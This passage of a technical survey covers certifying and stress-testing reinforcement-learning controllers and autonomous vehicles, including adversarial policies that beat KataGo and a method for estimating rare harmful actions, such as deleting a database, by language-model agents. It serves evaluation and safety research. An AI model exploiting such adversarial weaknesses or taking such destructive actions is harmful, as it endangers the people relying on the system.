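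Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, use a third kind of certificate, which proves that a system is contracting. This means that any two of its trajectories move closer together over time. The stop-line car is contracting because two copies with the same sensor error get 20% closer at every step. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated drone whose state has 10 numbers, and certified contraction throughout a region of states.

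Contraction requires a certain quantity never to be positive, and whether interval bounds could prove this depended on how the quantity was written. In a small example, the bounds ranged from −5.75 to 1.5 for the usual formula and from −5 to 0 for an equivalent one, so only the second proved contraction. However, Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that the drone stays in the certified region, and some simulated flights left it before returning.

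*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) presents the third system, which chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. The paper uses a neural network verifier to prove that, for each dose, the current concentration plus the peak that the new dose would add never exceeds the limit. It then uses a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to extend this result to any number of doses. By the time of the next dose, the concentration from earlier doses has peaked and can only fall, so the same argument applies again.

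| System | State used in the proof | Horizon | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 numbers | Unlimited | 2 seconds with the exact losing set, 19 without, including repair |
| Drone | 10 numbers | Unlimited while the drone stays in the region | 644 seconds, including training |
| Antibiotic dosing | 1 number (drug concentration) | Any number of doses | Not reported |

Sirman and colleagues argue that step-by-step reachability can't give unlimited guarantees because its errors compound. The cruise control result is an exception, but that system has a two-number state and a controller built from cells. The dosing network learned from example doses instead of by reinforcement learning, although the proof method doesn't depend on how a network was trained.

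All three proofs assume that the controller reads the true state, so they don't cover an adversary that alters observations. An evaluator would have to add the sensor error as an extra input, which makes the problem larger and the bounds looser.

### Bounding the reward with a learned model

These proofs need equations for the environment, which reinforcement learning often does without. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, instead train a neural network to predict the next state and reward. Their method, CAROL, then runs the policy and this learned model on ranges of values, a technique called abstract interpretation. This closely resembles reachability analysis but also keeps a running total of the reward.

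In their small example, the state s starts at 1 and the policy takes an action a equal to the state it observes. The reward is s + a, and the next state is s + a plus random noise that averages zero. The adversary may shift each observation by up to 0.5. The table leaves out the noise.

| Step | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
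| Total | | | 4 to 8 |

The expected return is 6 with no attack, and the guaranteed minimum under attack is 4. The minimum is exact in this case because an adversary can produce it by subtracting 0.5 from both observations.

For a real task, CAROL draws a starting state and the random noise, computes the lowest possible return for that draw, and averages the results of N draws. Yang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case return is no lower than

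average − √(variance / (δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) × C.

The first deduction accounts for the limited number of draws, and the second for errors in the learned model. CAROL widens each predicted state by a margin of error, and δ_E is the probability that the model is off by more than this margin. T is the number of steps, and C is a constant. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, even though it covers every admissible adversary.

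Both deductions can be large. Yang and colleagues used 25 starting states in their experiments, so the first would be 0.89 standard deviations for 95% confidence. With their δ_E of 0.1, the second is 65% of C after 10 steps and 88% after 20. The certified values they plot are the averages before either deduction, so an evaluator shouldn't read them as guaranteed minimums. The model's error rate also comes from recorded data, and an adversary may push the agent into states where the model is less accurate.

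Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its certified values were consistently higher than those of SA-PPO, RADIAL and MBPO, the ordinary method on which CAROL is based. But CAROL could no longer give a good bound for Ant at 10 steps or for HalfCheetah at 20, while full episodes on these robots can last 1,000 steps. The certificates also used a budget of 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller than the budgets in the attack tests below. The table gives average rewards without an attack and under MaxDiff.

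| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 → 2,874 | 3,424 → 3,214 | 3,547 → 3,100 | 3,290 → 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 → 406 | 5,369 → 5,327 | 4,694 → 4,479 | 5,697 → 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 → 2,315 | 3,194 → 3,232 | 3,687 → 3,410 | 5,822 → 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 → 3,617 | 4,272 → 4,444 | 2,935 → 3,023 | 3,784 → 3,774 |

CAROL did best under the MaxDiff attack on Ant and HalfCheetah, but MaxDiff is a weak attack. PA-AD lowered an SA-PPO agent's reward further on Ant. The results in the table are therefore loose upper bounds on worst-case reward, and the certificates cover too few steps to give a useful lower bound.

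### Should the certificate cover safety or reward?

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue that evaluators should certify safety under attack and judge reward only in normal conditions. They consider attacks rare, and during one, it matters far more for a car to avoid a crash than to arrive on time, but a single reward figure combines the two.

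In their highway simulation, a certificate that the return is at least 1.5 doesn't rule out a crash. A car earns 0.5 per step for high speed and 0.1 per step for keeping to the right lane, and loses 1 for a collision or a near miss. A car that speeds for 10 steps and then crashes earns 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4, while a slow car that stays safely in the right lane for 15 steps earns 15 × 0.1 = 1.5.

They instead certify the largest disturbance to the camera image that can't lead to an unsafe state within a set number of steps. One network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from the image, and another chooses an action from those positions. At each step, the method bounds the possible position estimates and the actions they could cause, then follows every such action in a simulator, stopping as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. This resembles CROP's tree search but checks for safety instead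 of adding up reward.

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik tested the method over 5, 10 and 15 steps in three driving scenarios. At 15 steps it had to explore less than 0.001% of all possible action sequences, because most disturbances could lead the agent to only a few different actions. Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training gave useful safety certificates. Combining RADIAL with extra training for the position network gave good certificates and high normal reward in all three scenarios.

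The argument is strongest for deliberate attacks, which may well be rare, and weaker when the adversary represents ordinary sensor error, which is present on every drive. If a small bias in a position sensor can leave a car parked at the roadside, the car is safe but doesn't work, and a safety certificate wouldn't reveal this. The proof for the dosing system has a similar gap. It covers only overdoses, so a network that always gave a tiny dose would pass, even though too little vancomycin can leave an infection untreated.

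A worst-case return can also reflect how bad a failure is, whereas a safety certificate does not distinguish a scraped bumper from a fatal crash if both count as unsafe. The two guarantees can coincide, as they do for the lane-keeping agent if its guaranteed return is the full 1,000 points.

For driving, a separate safety certificate is the better starting point, because higher speed should not make up for a collision. If disturbances are routine, the evaluator should also certify that the car makes progress, either by a minimum return or a proof that it reaches its destination.

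### When the model is wrong

A reachability proof or barrier certificate applies to the real system only if that system behaves like the model. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 41 m to stop when the friction coefficient is 0.5, but about 204 m on ice, where the coefficient is 0.1. A certificate based on the first figure does not hold on ice, however carefully the evaluator checked the proof.

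The proof can allow for some error in the model. Suppose the stop-line car may end each step up to m meters from the position given by the formula. The same calculation as before shows that the car can go at most 0.5 + 5m meters past the line, so it avoids the wall as long as m is below 0.3. The evaluator can check whether the model's errors stay below 30 cm per step in recorded drives, though this can't prove that a larger error will never occur. Marzari and colleagues list model mismatch as an open problem, along with the question of whether a guarantee should cover one environment or a set of them.

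A formal statement can also leave out part of the real situation. In the vancomycin proof, the total concentration includes only the doses that the controller gives. Drug already in the patient's blood affects the first dose but is not counted in the total. The same reasoning could probably cover this earlier drug, but the theorem as stated does not.

Camera images are harder to model than motion because no equation gives every image a camera might produce from a given position, in every kind of light and weather. According to Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, earlier proofs for systems with cameras and similar sensors needed strong assumptions, such as an accurate model that generates realistic images or a state that stays close to the training data. Their method takes images from a simulator, so it covers small pixel changes to simulated scenes but not the differences between those scenes and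 real ones.

The lane-keeping specification avoids images by assuming that the vision system's position error is at most 10 cm, except in up to seven faulty readings. The agent's state contains only a few numbers, so it is a much better candidate for reachability analysis than for smoothing. As with any episode budget, the evaluator would need a separate set of states for each number of faults so far, from zero to seven. A successful proof would show that the car stays in its lane if the vision errors stay within these limits. The evaluator can find out whether they do on real roads with real cameras only by testing.

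## Searching simulations for failures and estimating how often they occur

The lane-keeping specification excludes other vehicles, fog and glare, and nobody has equations for them that are accurate enough for a proof. A simulator can include all three, at least roughly. An evaluator can then search for crashes by letting an adversary control the simulated surroundings, or run many ordinary drives and count the crashes.

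### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Many dangers on the road come from outside the car, such as a driver cutting in too closely, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, or low sun washing out the camera image. To test for these, the evaluator lets the adversary choose the routes and speeds of other road users, or settings such as rain, fog and road friction.

This adversary needs limits as much as one that alters sensor readings. Suppose a truck is traveling at 25 m/s when another vehicle cuts in ahead of it at a steady 15 m/s. If the gap is 10 m, the truck has to brake at 10²/(2 × 10) = 5 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is hard but possible. If the gap is 5 m, it has to brake at 10 m/s², but a truck can only manage about 7 m/s². An adversary free to choose the gap will make it so small that no driving software could avoid the collision.

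In published tests, simulated accidents are often not the fault of the car under test. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collected counts of such accidents.

| Test method | Accidents | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 |
| Carla Leaderboard | 104 | 25 |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 |

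Tests can also be too easy. Suppose a car merges onto a main road at the same speed as a car already on it, and the two collide only if both are within 5 m of the merge point at the same time. A merging car that ignores the other one will crash only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 m or less. If the evaluator picks this difference at random between −100 and 100 m, the merging car passes 90% of the tests.

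Li and colleagues recommend the hardest test that still leaves the car at least one safe response. Working out whether a safe response exists can be as difficult as building a safe autopilot, so they use short scenes with a single conflict, in which the other vehicle has priority and obeys the traffic rules. Any crash is then clearly the tested car's fault. But these scenes exclude drivers who run red lights, whom real cars have to cope with. It seems better to judge the car by whether it could have avoided the crash than by who was to blame.

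*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports how 21 people who test cars at one carmaker assessed 17 studies of testing methods. They valued tests at the edge of what a car can handle, because those tests show the differences between systems most clearly. They doubted methods that reward an adversary only for causing rule violations, and attacks that change pixels in ways a real camera might never record. However, they took an attack using patterned clothing seriously, because they had seen clothing colors cause a system to miss pedestrians.

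### Searching for the likeliest failure

An evaluator can give each disturbance a probability, rather than only allowing or forbidding it, and search for failures that are reasonably likely. Adaptive stress testing (AST) does this with reinforcement learning. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability density as a reward. Over an episode, these rewards sum to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence, so more likely sequences receive a higher total. If the episode ends without a crash, the adversary receives a fixed penalty plus another that grows with the closest distance between the vehicles. The second penalty is smaller for near misses, which helps guide the search before it has found any crashes.

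The penalty for not causing a crash has to be large enough. Suppose ordinary noise has a log-likelihood of −1,500 and the most likely crash has −2,900. With a penalty of 1,000, an ordinary drive scores −2,500, so the adversary does better by not causing a crash. With a penalty of 10,000, the ordinary drive scores −11,500, so the adversary does better by causing one.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) tends to find one failure pattern and repeat it, a problem known as mode collapse. Finding the most likely crash is also not enough to estimate how probable crashes are overall, because a failure that can happen in a million slightly different ways may be more common than one with a single, more likely path.

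Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) searches for a wider variety of failures using a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data.

1. Draw disturbance sequences from the probability model and simulate each one.
2. Score each run by how close the vehicles came to each other.
3. Keep the most dangerous runs and train the diffusion model on them.
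4. Generate new sequences with the diffusion model and repeat from step 2.

DiFS can miss a type of failure that gives little warning. If the vehicles stay far apart until just before the crash, slightly milder versions of the same sequence look safe, and step 3 discards them.

### A commercial truck in simulation

Researchers had mostly tried these methods on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) applied both to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, which develops the truck, supported the work and employs three of the nine authors.

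In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The adversary can only add errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation grows with distance and is 2 m along the road for a vehicle 50 m ahead. AST and DiFS each trained for 1,000 episodes before the test runs below.

| Method | Test runs | Time | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood of collisions | Typical relative speed at impact |
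|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random noise | 2,000 | 26 h 14 min | 0% | n/a | n/a |
| AST | 300 | 5 h 32 min | 94.6% | −2,870 | 13 m/s |
| DiFS | 300 | 3 h 53 min | 3.1% | −1,491 | 11 m/s |

A simple textbook driving model crashed in 40.1% of random-noise runs, so the truck's software is much harder to make fail. Both searches still found collisions that 2,000 ordinary runs had missed.

The 94.6% and 3.1% are the searches' success rates, not the truck's crash rate. Although "importance sampling" is in its title, the study doesn't estimate a crash probability. The two searches' log-likelihoods differ by about 1,380, so if the runs were about equally long, a typical AST collision was less likely than a typical DiFS collision by a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹.

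That factor depends heavily on the noise model, which draws a new error at every step. AST caused collisions by pushing the perceived position to the left for much of the maneuver. Independent errors would almost never do this, but a badly calibrated sensor could do it on every reading. Warner and colleagues treat their noise as an upper bound on sensor error, so a sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe. This doesn't follow if the real sensor's errors are smaller but steady.

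DiFS produced nine collisions and ten near misses. Warner and colleagues classify four of the collisions as unavoidable because at some point the truck would have needed to brake at more than 7 m/s² to prevent them. They attribute the other five to the planner. This rule may undercount the planner's failures, since the truck may need to brake that hard only because it reacted late.

Like the learned attacks on simulated robots, AST depended heavily on its settings. In the tuning runs, it caused collisions in 96% of episodes with a learning rate of 0.0003, but in only 3% with a rate of 0.001 or 0.00005.

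Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, which describes many sequences as combinations of a few shared patterns, to find what the AST collisions had in common. The errors fell into three groups. Replaying a typical sequence from each group caused collisions again, including in similar scenarios, so engineers can address a few patterns instead of hundreds of separate crashes. The patterns also contained a pointless push to the right just before impact, which was an artifact of how AST had learned.

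### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In board games, the rules determine which disturbances are plausible, because the adversary can only make legal moves. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, called adversarial policies, to beat one of these programs, KataGo.

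KataGo learned by playing against itself. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, by tricking it into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to be superhuman, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

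Training this adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Amateurs could beat it at Go, but a Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from ring positions. A later version, using 32 search steps per move, won all 50 games against the old adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary further against this version, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move.

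*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: more training on ring positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defense, and a different type of neural network, the vision transformer. The table gives results for several attackers. The figures for the December 2023 version also appear in *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research organization FAR.AI.

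| Defended program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program and attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker from the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same program and new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
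| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped, in that the new attacker against the nine-round program hardly ever won once the program searched more deeply. But that attacker needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat at 512 steps. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people easily learn to defend against. Another was completely different and led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

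Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a varied population of opponents as a possible solution. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of two such methods in a two-player fighting game. Both generally made agents harder to exploit than ordinary training did, but a newly trained attacker still beat agents trained with every method more than half the time.

An evaluator should therefore train new attackers after every change to an agent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and most drivers are not trying to cause a crash. But enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

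### How bad and how often

KataGo's weakness was both severe and extremely rare in ordinary play. An evaluator can't work out the probability of failure from the worst case, or the worst case from the probability. A search can show that a failure is possible, but estimating how often failures occur requires runs drawn from realistic conditions, or a correction for how the simulated conditions differ from realistic ones.

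The simplest estimate comes from a test with no failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. So with 95% confidence, the failure probability is at most about 3/n. For the truck's 2,000 collision-free runs, this upper limit is 0.15%, or one collision in about 670 cut-ins.

The same rule works for distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the ISO 21448 standard applies it to road tests of driver-assistance systems. If the accepted rate is one event per million kilometers, the system must drive 3 million kilometers without an event. If an event occurs, the tester can't simply drive further to make up for it, because extra chances would make an unsafe system more likely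 to pass.

This test also rejects many good systems. One that is twice as safe as required would average 1.5 events in 3 million kilometers, so it would pass only 22% of the time. One that is ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. Allowing one event raises the required distance to 4.7 million kilometers, but the system that is ten times as safe would then pass 92% of the time. The tester has to decide how many events to allow before the test starts.

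Estimating a small failure probability accurately takes far more runs than setting an upper limit on it. If each run fails with probability p, the number of failures in n runs has a mean of np and a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the failure probability is one in a million, that means 100 million runs, and about a third of such estimates would still be off by more than 10%. The truck simulation took 47 seconds per run, so 100 million runs would take about 150 years.

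A proof can greatly reduce this number. Suppose an evaluator proves that the lane-keeping car stays in its lane whenever sensor noise is within its limits. Noise exceeds those limits in about one episode in 600, so the evaluator only has to simulate the episodes where it does. If 3,000 of them produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% for these episodes and 0.001/600, or about 1.7 in a million, for all episodes. Reaching the same limit would take 1.8 million ordinary runs. Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar method for road tests, in which the rate of a triggering event is multiplied by the chance that it leads to dangerous behavior. If both figures are estimates, the chances that each is wrong add up.

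### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than in reality, then weights each failure to correct for this. If a condition has probability p in reality and q in the simulation, a failure under it counts as p/q of a failure. The estimated failure rate is the failures' total weight divided by the number of runs.

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues searched for failures in agents controlling a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. Ordinary random testing could find no failures, sometimes even with as much computing as the agent's training had used. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide much training data, so they trained a network on the failures of weaker agents, such as earlier versions from the same training run. The network predicted which starting conditions were likely to cause failures, and testing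 those conditions found failures in minutes to hours instead of days. This method works only if the final agent fails in situations similar to those in which the weaker agents failed.

They also found that the most accurate estimate comes from sampling each starting condition in proportion to its normal probability times the square root of its failure probability. A condition that leads to failure 1% of the time should therefore be sampled a tenth as often, relative to its normal frequency, as one that always leads to failure.

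Importance sampling can give a stable estimate that is badly wrong. Suppose a car crashes if it meets severe glare, which happens on one drive in a million, or if a sensor drops out, which happens on nine drives in a million. The true crash probability is 10 in a million. An evaluator who knows only about glare simulates it in half of the runs and uses ordinary conditions in the other half. In 1,000 runs, about 500 crash because of glare. Each crash has a weight of 0.000002, so the estimate is one in a million, a tenth of the true probability. This estimate barely changes from one batch of runs to the next.

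About one batch in 220 includes a dropout, which has a weight of 2. The estimate for that batch jumps to 0.2%, which is 200 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many batches is correct, but no single batch gives an estimate close to the truth.

A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, it is about 500 when only glare crashes occur and falls to 1 when a dropout appears. But almost all batches contain no dropout, so in those batches it gives no warning.

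Subset simulation splits a rare failure into a series of more common events. To estimate how often vehicles collide, for example, it might start with 1,000 ordinary runs and find the distance that separates the closest 10% from the rest. It then makes small random changes to the disturbances in those 100 runs, keeping only changes that leave the vehicles at least that close, until it has 1,000 new runs. The closest 10% of these set the next distance threshold, and the process repeats. If collisions make up 10% of the sixth set of runs, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

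Under ideal conditions, the relative error at each level is √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)) = 9.5%. The squared errors add up over six levels, so the total relative error is √6 × 9.5% ≈ 23%. Reaching this accuracy takes about 6,000 runs, compared with about 18.5 million for ordinary sampling.

The calculation assumes that the runs at each level are independent, but each new run is a modified copy of an earlier one. If this correlation makes the variance four times as large, the error doubles to 46%. Like DiFS, subset simulation can lose a type of crash that gives little warning. Repeating the procedure from new random runs can reveal both problems, although the repetitions may all miss the same rare type of crash. The practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues said they already use similar techniques, but that the large number of variables in a traffic scene is a serious limitation.

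### Certifying a set of starting states

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, developed a method for checking whether a set of starting states that are safe under a simplified model are also safe in a more accurate simulator. The method first learns roughly where in the set the failures are, then draws some samples from that region and the rest from the normal distribution.

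The normal samples keep the weights under control. If a share s comes from the dangerous region, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − s). With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is then no higher than

average + √(2 × variance × ln(2/β) / n) + 7 × ln(2/β) × W / (3(n − 1)),

where the average and variance are those of the weighted failures in n runs.

In one test, a car had to brake behind another. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 m/s², but in the simulation the car braked at only 3 m/s². About 0.85% of starting states in the supposedly safe set led to a collision, and most of these were near the set's edge. The upper limit from importance sampling approached the true value faster than the limit from ordinary sampling. In a second test, a simulated drone had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the limits were 1.38% and 1.43%, and the true value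 was about 1.37%.

The formula is much less useful for very rare failures than for these. With 95% confidence and s = 0.15, it takes about 10 million runs for the last term alone to fall to one in a million, however well the method has located the failures. Ordinary sampling needs only 3 million runs to reach a limit of one in a million if none of them fail. In the glare example, the formula gives a limit of about 1.7% after 1,000 runs, which is correct but useless. Only the samples from normal conditions protect against failures outside the suspected region, and the method uses fewer of them than ordinary testing does.

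### Rare failures of language-model agents

AI agents that use language models to run code or manage files have a similar problem. Because such an agent chooses its words and commands partly at random, it may behave well almost every time and still have a tiny chance of deleting a database. A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run would be expected about once in a billion runs.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of a rare event with importance sampling. They adjust a copy of the model's weights until the event becomes common, generate text with the copy, and weight each result by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the copy. The method needs no examples of the event to start.

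A text's weight is the product of one factor per token (word fragment), so the weights can become unstable, as they do in Advis over long episodes. If the two models' probabilities differ by only 10% per token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 200-token text changes by a factor of about 190 million. Yang and colleagues therefore limit how far the copy departs from the original, and tighten this limit when the effective sample size drops.

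The method was tested on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. The events were features of text written by two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2. In one group of tests, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, including the compute used to train the copy. For such events on the smaller model, 128 samples gave estimates that were usually within a factor of 16 of the true probability. An error that large may be acceptable if we otherwise wouldn't know whether a failure occurs once in a million runs or once in a billion. But because the tests covered only text from small models, they don't show how well the method works for agents that carry out long tasks.

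### Testing the search itself

An evaluator can check a search method on a problem with a known answer. Dietrich and colleagues ran 100 million ordinary simulations to find the true failure probability in each of their tests. If the simulator is too slow for that, the evaluator could use a milder, more common failure, such as coming within 2 m of another vehicle. If that happens once in 1,000 runs, 100,000 ordinary runs will give its probability to within about 10%.

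The evaluator can also plant a fault, for example by making the simulated truck ignore vehicles at one angle, and ask colleagues who don't know about it to run the search. If they don't find it, they may well be missing real faults too.

Another check is to run several searches from different random starts. If each one finds a new type of failure, others probably remain. Counting types of failure rather than crashes is important because many crashes can have the same cause. Li and colleagues describe a testing tool that produced 52 accidents, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with changes to objects that didn't affect the tested car.

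An agent that passes the hardest tests may still fail easier ones. Li and colleagues tested eight open-source autopilots and found that most could pass a difficult test and fail an easier version of it. An evaluator who tests only the smallest gap at which a truck can still avoid a collision could therefore miss a crash at a larger gap.

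## What a deployment decision requires

Someone eventually has to use the attacks, proofs and simulations to decide whether the car may drive. Sun and colleagues call worst-case evaluation important for high-stakes applications. Calling it a requirement is a stronger claim, which could mean that nobody can certify an agent without it, that a law or standard mandates it, or that a careful developer should do it even if neither of these is true.

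### What a certificate logically requires

A certificate of minimum return has to hold for every admissible adversary, including the worst one, so certified robustness requires worst-case reasoning by definition.

An agent can have a valid certificate even if nobody has ever attacked it, because the proof doesn't have to find the worst adversary or compute the exact worst-case return. The barrier function for the stop-line car rules out a collision without any search for attacks, and policy smoothing derives its lower bound on return from episodes that contain only random noise.

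A decision to deploy may not depend on a worst-case claim. It may depend instead on a claim about probability, such as "This car leaves its lane in fewer than one episode in a million." Enough random runs can support that claim if the roads in those runs resemble the ones on which the car will drive.

### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must design these systems for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and should make them resilient to errors and faults. The full wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 15*, requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article sets no budget, attack method or minimum score.

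*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which concerns changes such as a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images. Article 15 of the Act covers both. A developer could offer a worst-case test as evidence of either, but could also argue that other evidence shows an appropriate level of robustness.

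These obligations do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed their start dates in July. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Even then, Article 15 will not bind carmakers directly. The AI Act lists cars and aircraft among the products that remain under their own sector's rules, although the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new sector rules. The July regulation moved machinery to the same list, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The EU approves fully automated cars through a separate process, in which public authorities or their technical services assess the driving system against detailed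 specifications.

Several other texts deal more directly with vehicles and aircraft. The ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Text | Subject | What it asks of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Approval of self-driving vehicles | A safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring after approval |
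| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault or a cyberattack, such as a misread scene | A search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI, suitable data, and an argument that the system meets the requirements |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, including cars | A safety case that covers machine learning and later changes; the standard sets no pass mark |
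| 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Machine learning in aviation | Checks that a trained model is stable under small input changes and robust in adverse conditions |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Developers can include attack results and proofs in it, but none of these texts requires a norm-bounded attack search or a certified minimum return as a general condition for deployment. EASA's guidance comes closest, since it calls for stability checks and lists mathematical verification as one possible method, but it covers only supervised and unsupervised learning and does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

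The law does not require worst-case evaluation by the methods in the adversarial reinforcement learning literature. ISO 21448 does explicitly require anyone who follows it to look for rare and dangerous situations, so calling worst-case evaluation a legal requirement is closer to the truth in that sense.

### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains that they must do this before selling a vehicle, and that the agency can check compliance later. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. No federal standard sets a minimum level of skill for driving software, so a car can be legally certified without a mathematical certificate of robustness.

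Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began commercial service with a few of them in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification of an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency will consider how much the certification relied on Tesla's judgment that some federal standards don't apply to a car without the usual controls.

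Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, whereas Zoox, another robotaxi company, petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla has since answered 21 questions from the agency, but Rivers reports that the public version of the answers contains no information (2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Outsiders therefore can't assess Tesla's reasoning.

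The inquiry concerns whether the vehicle meets equipment rules, and NHTSA's document doesn't describe how Tesla trained the driving software. ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) describes a separate investigation into the software's role in several Tesla crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The lane-keeping specification excludes fog and glare, so a developer using it would need a reliable way to keep the agent from driving in those conditions.

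### A fault that appeared after 100 million miles

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the bus, passing near students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July and was adding about two million a week. Partly because of this mileage, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

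Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. It then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analyzing a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

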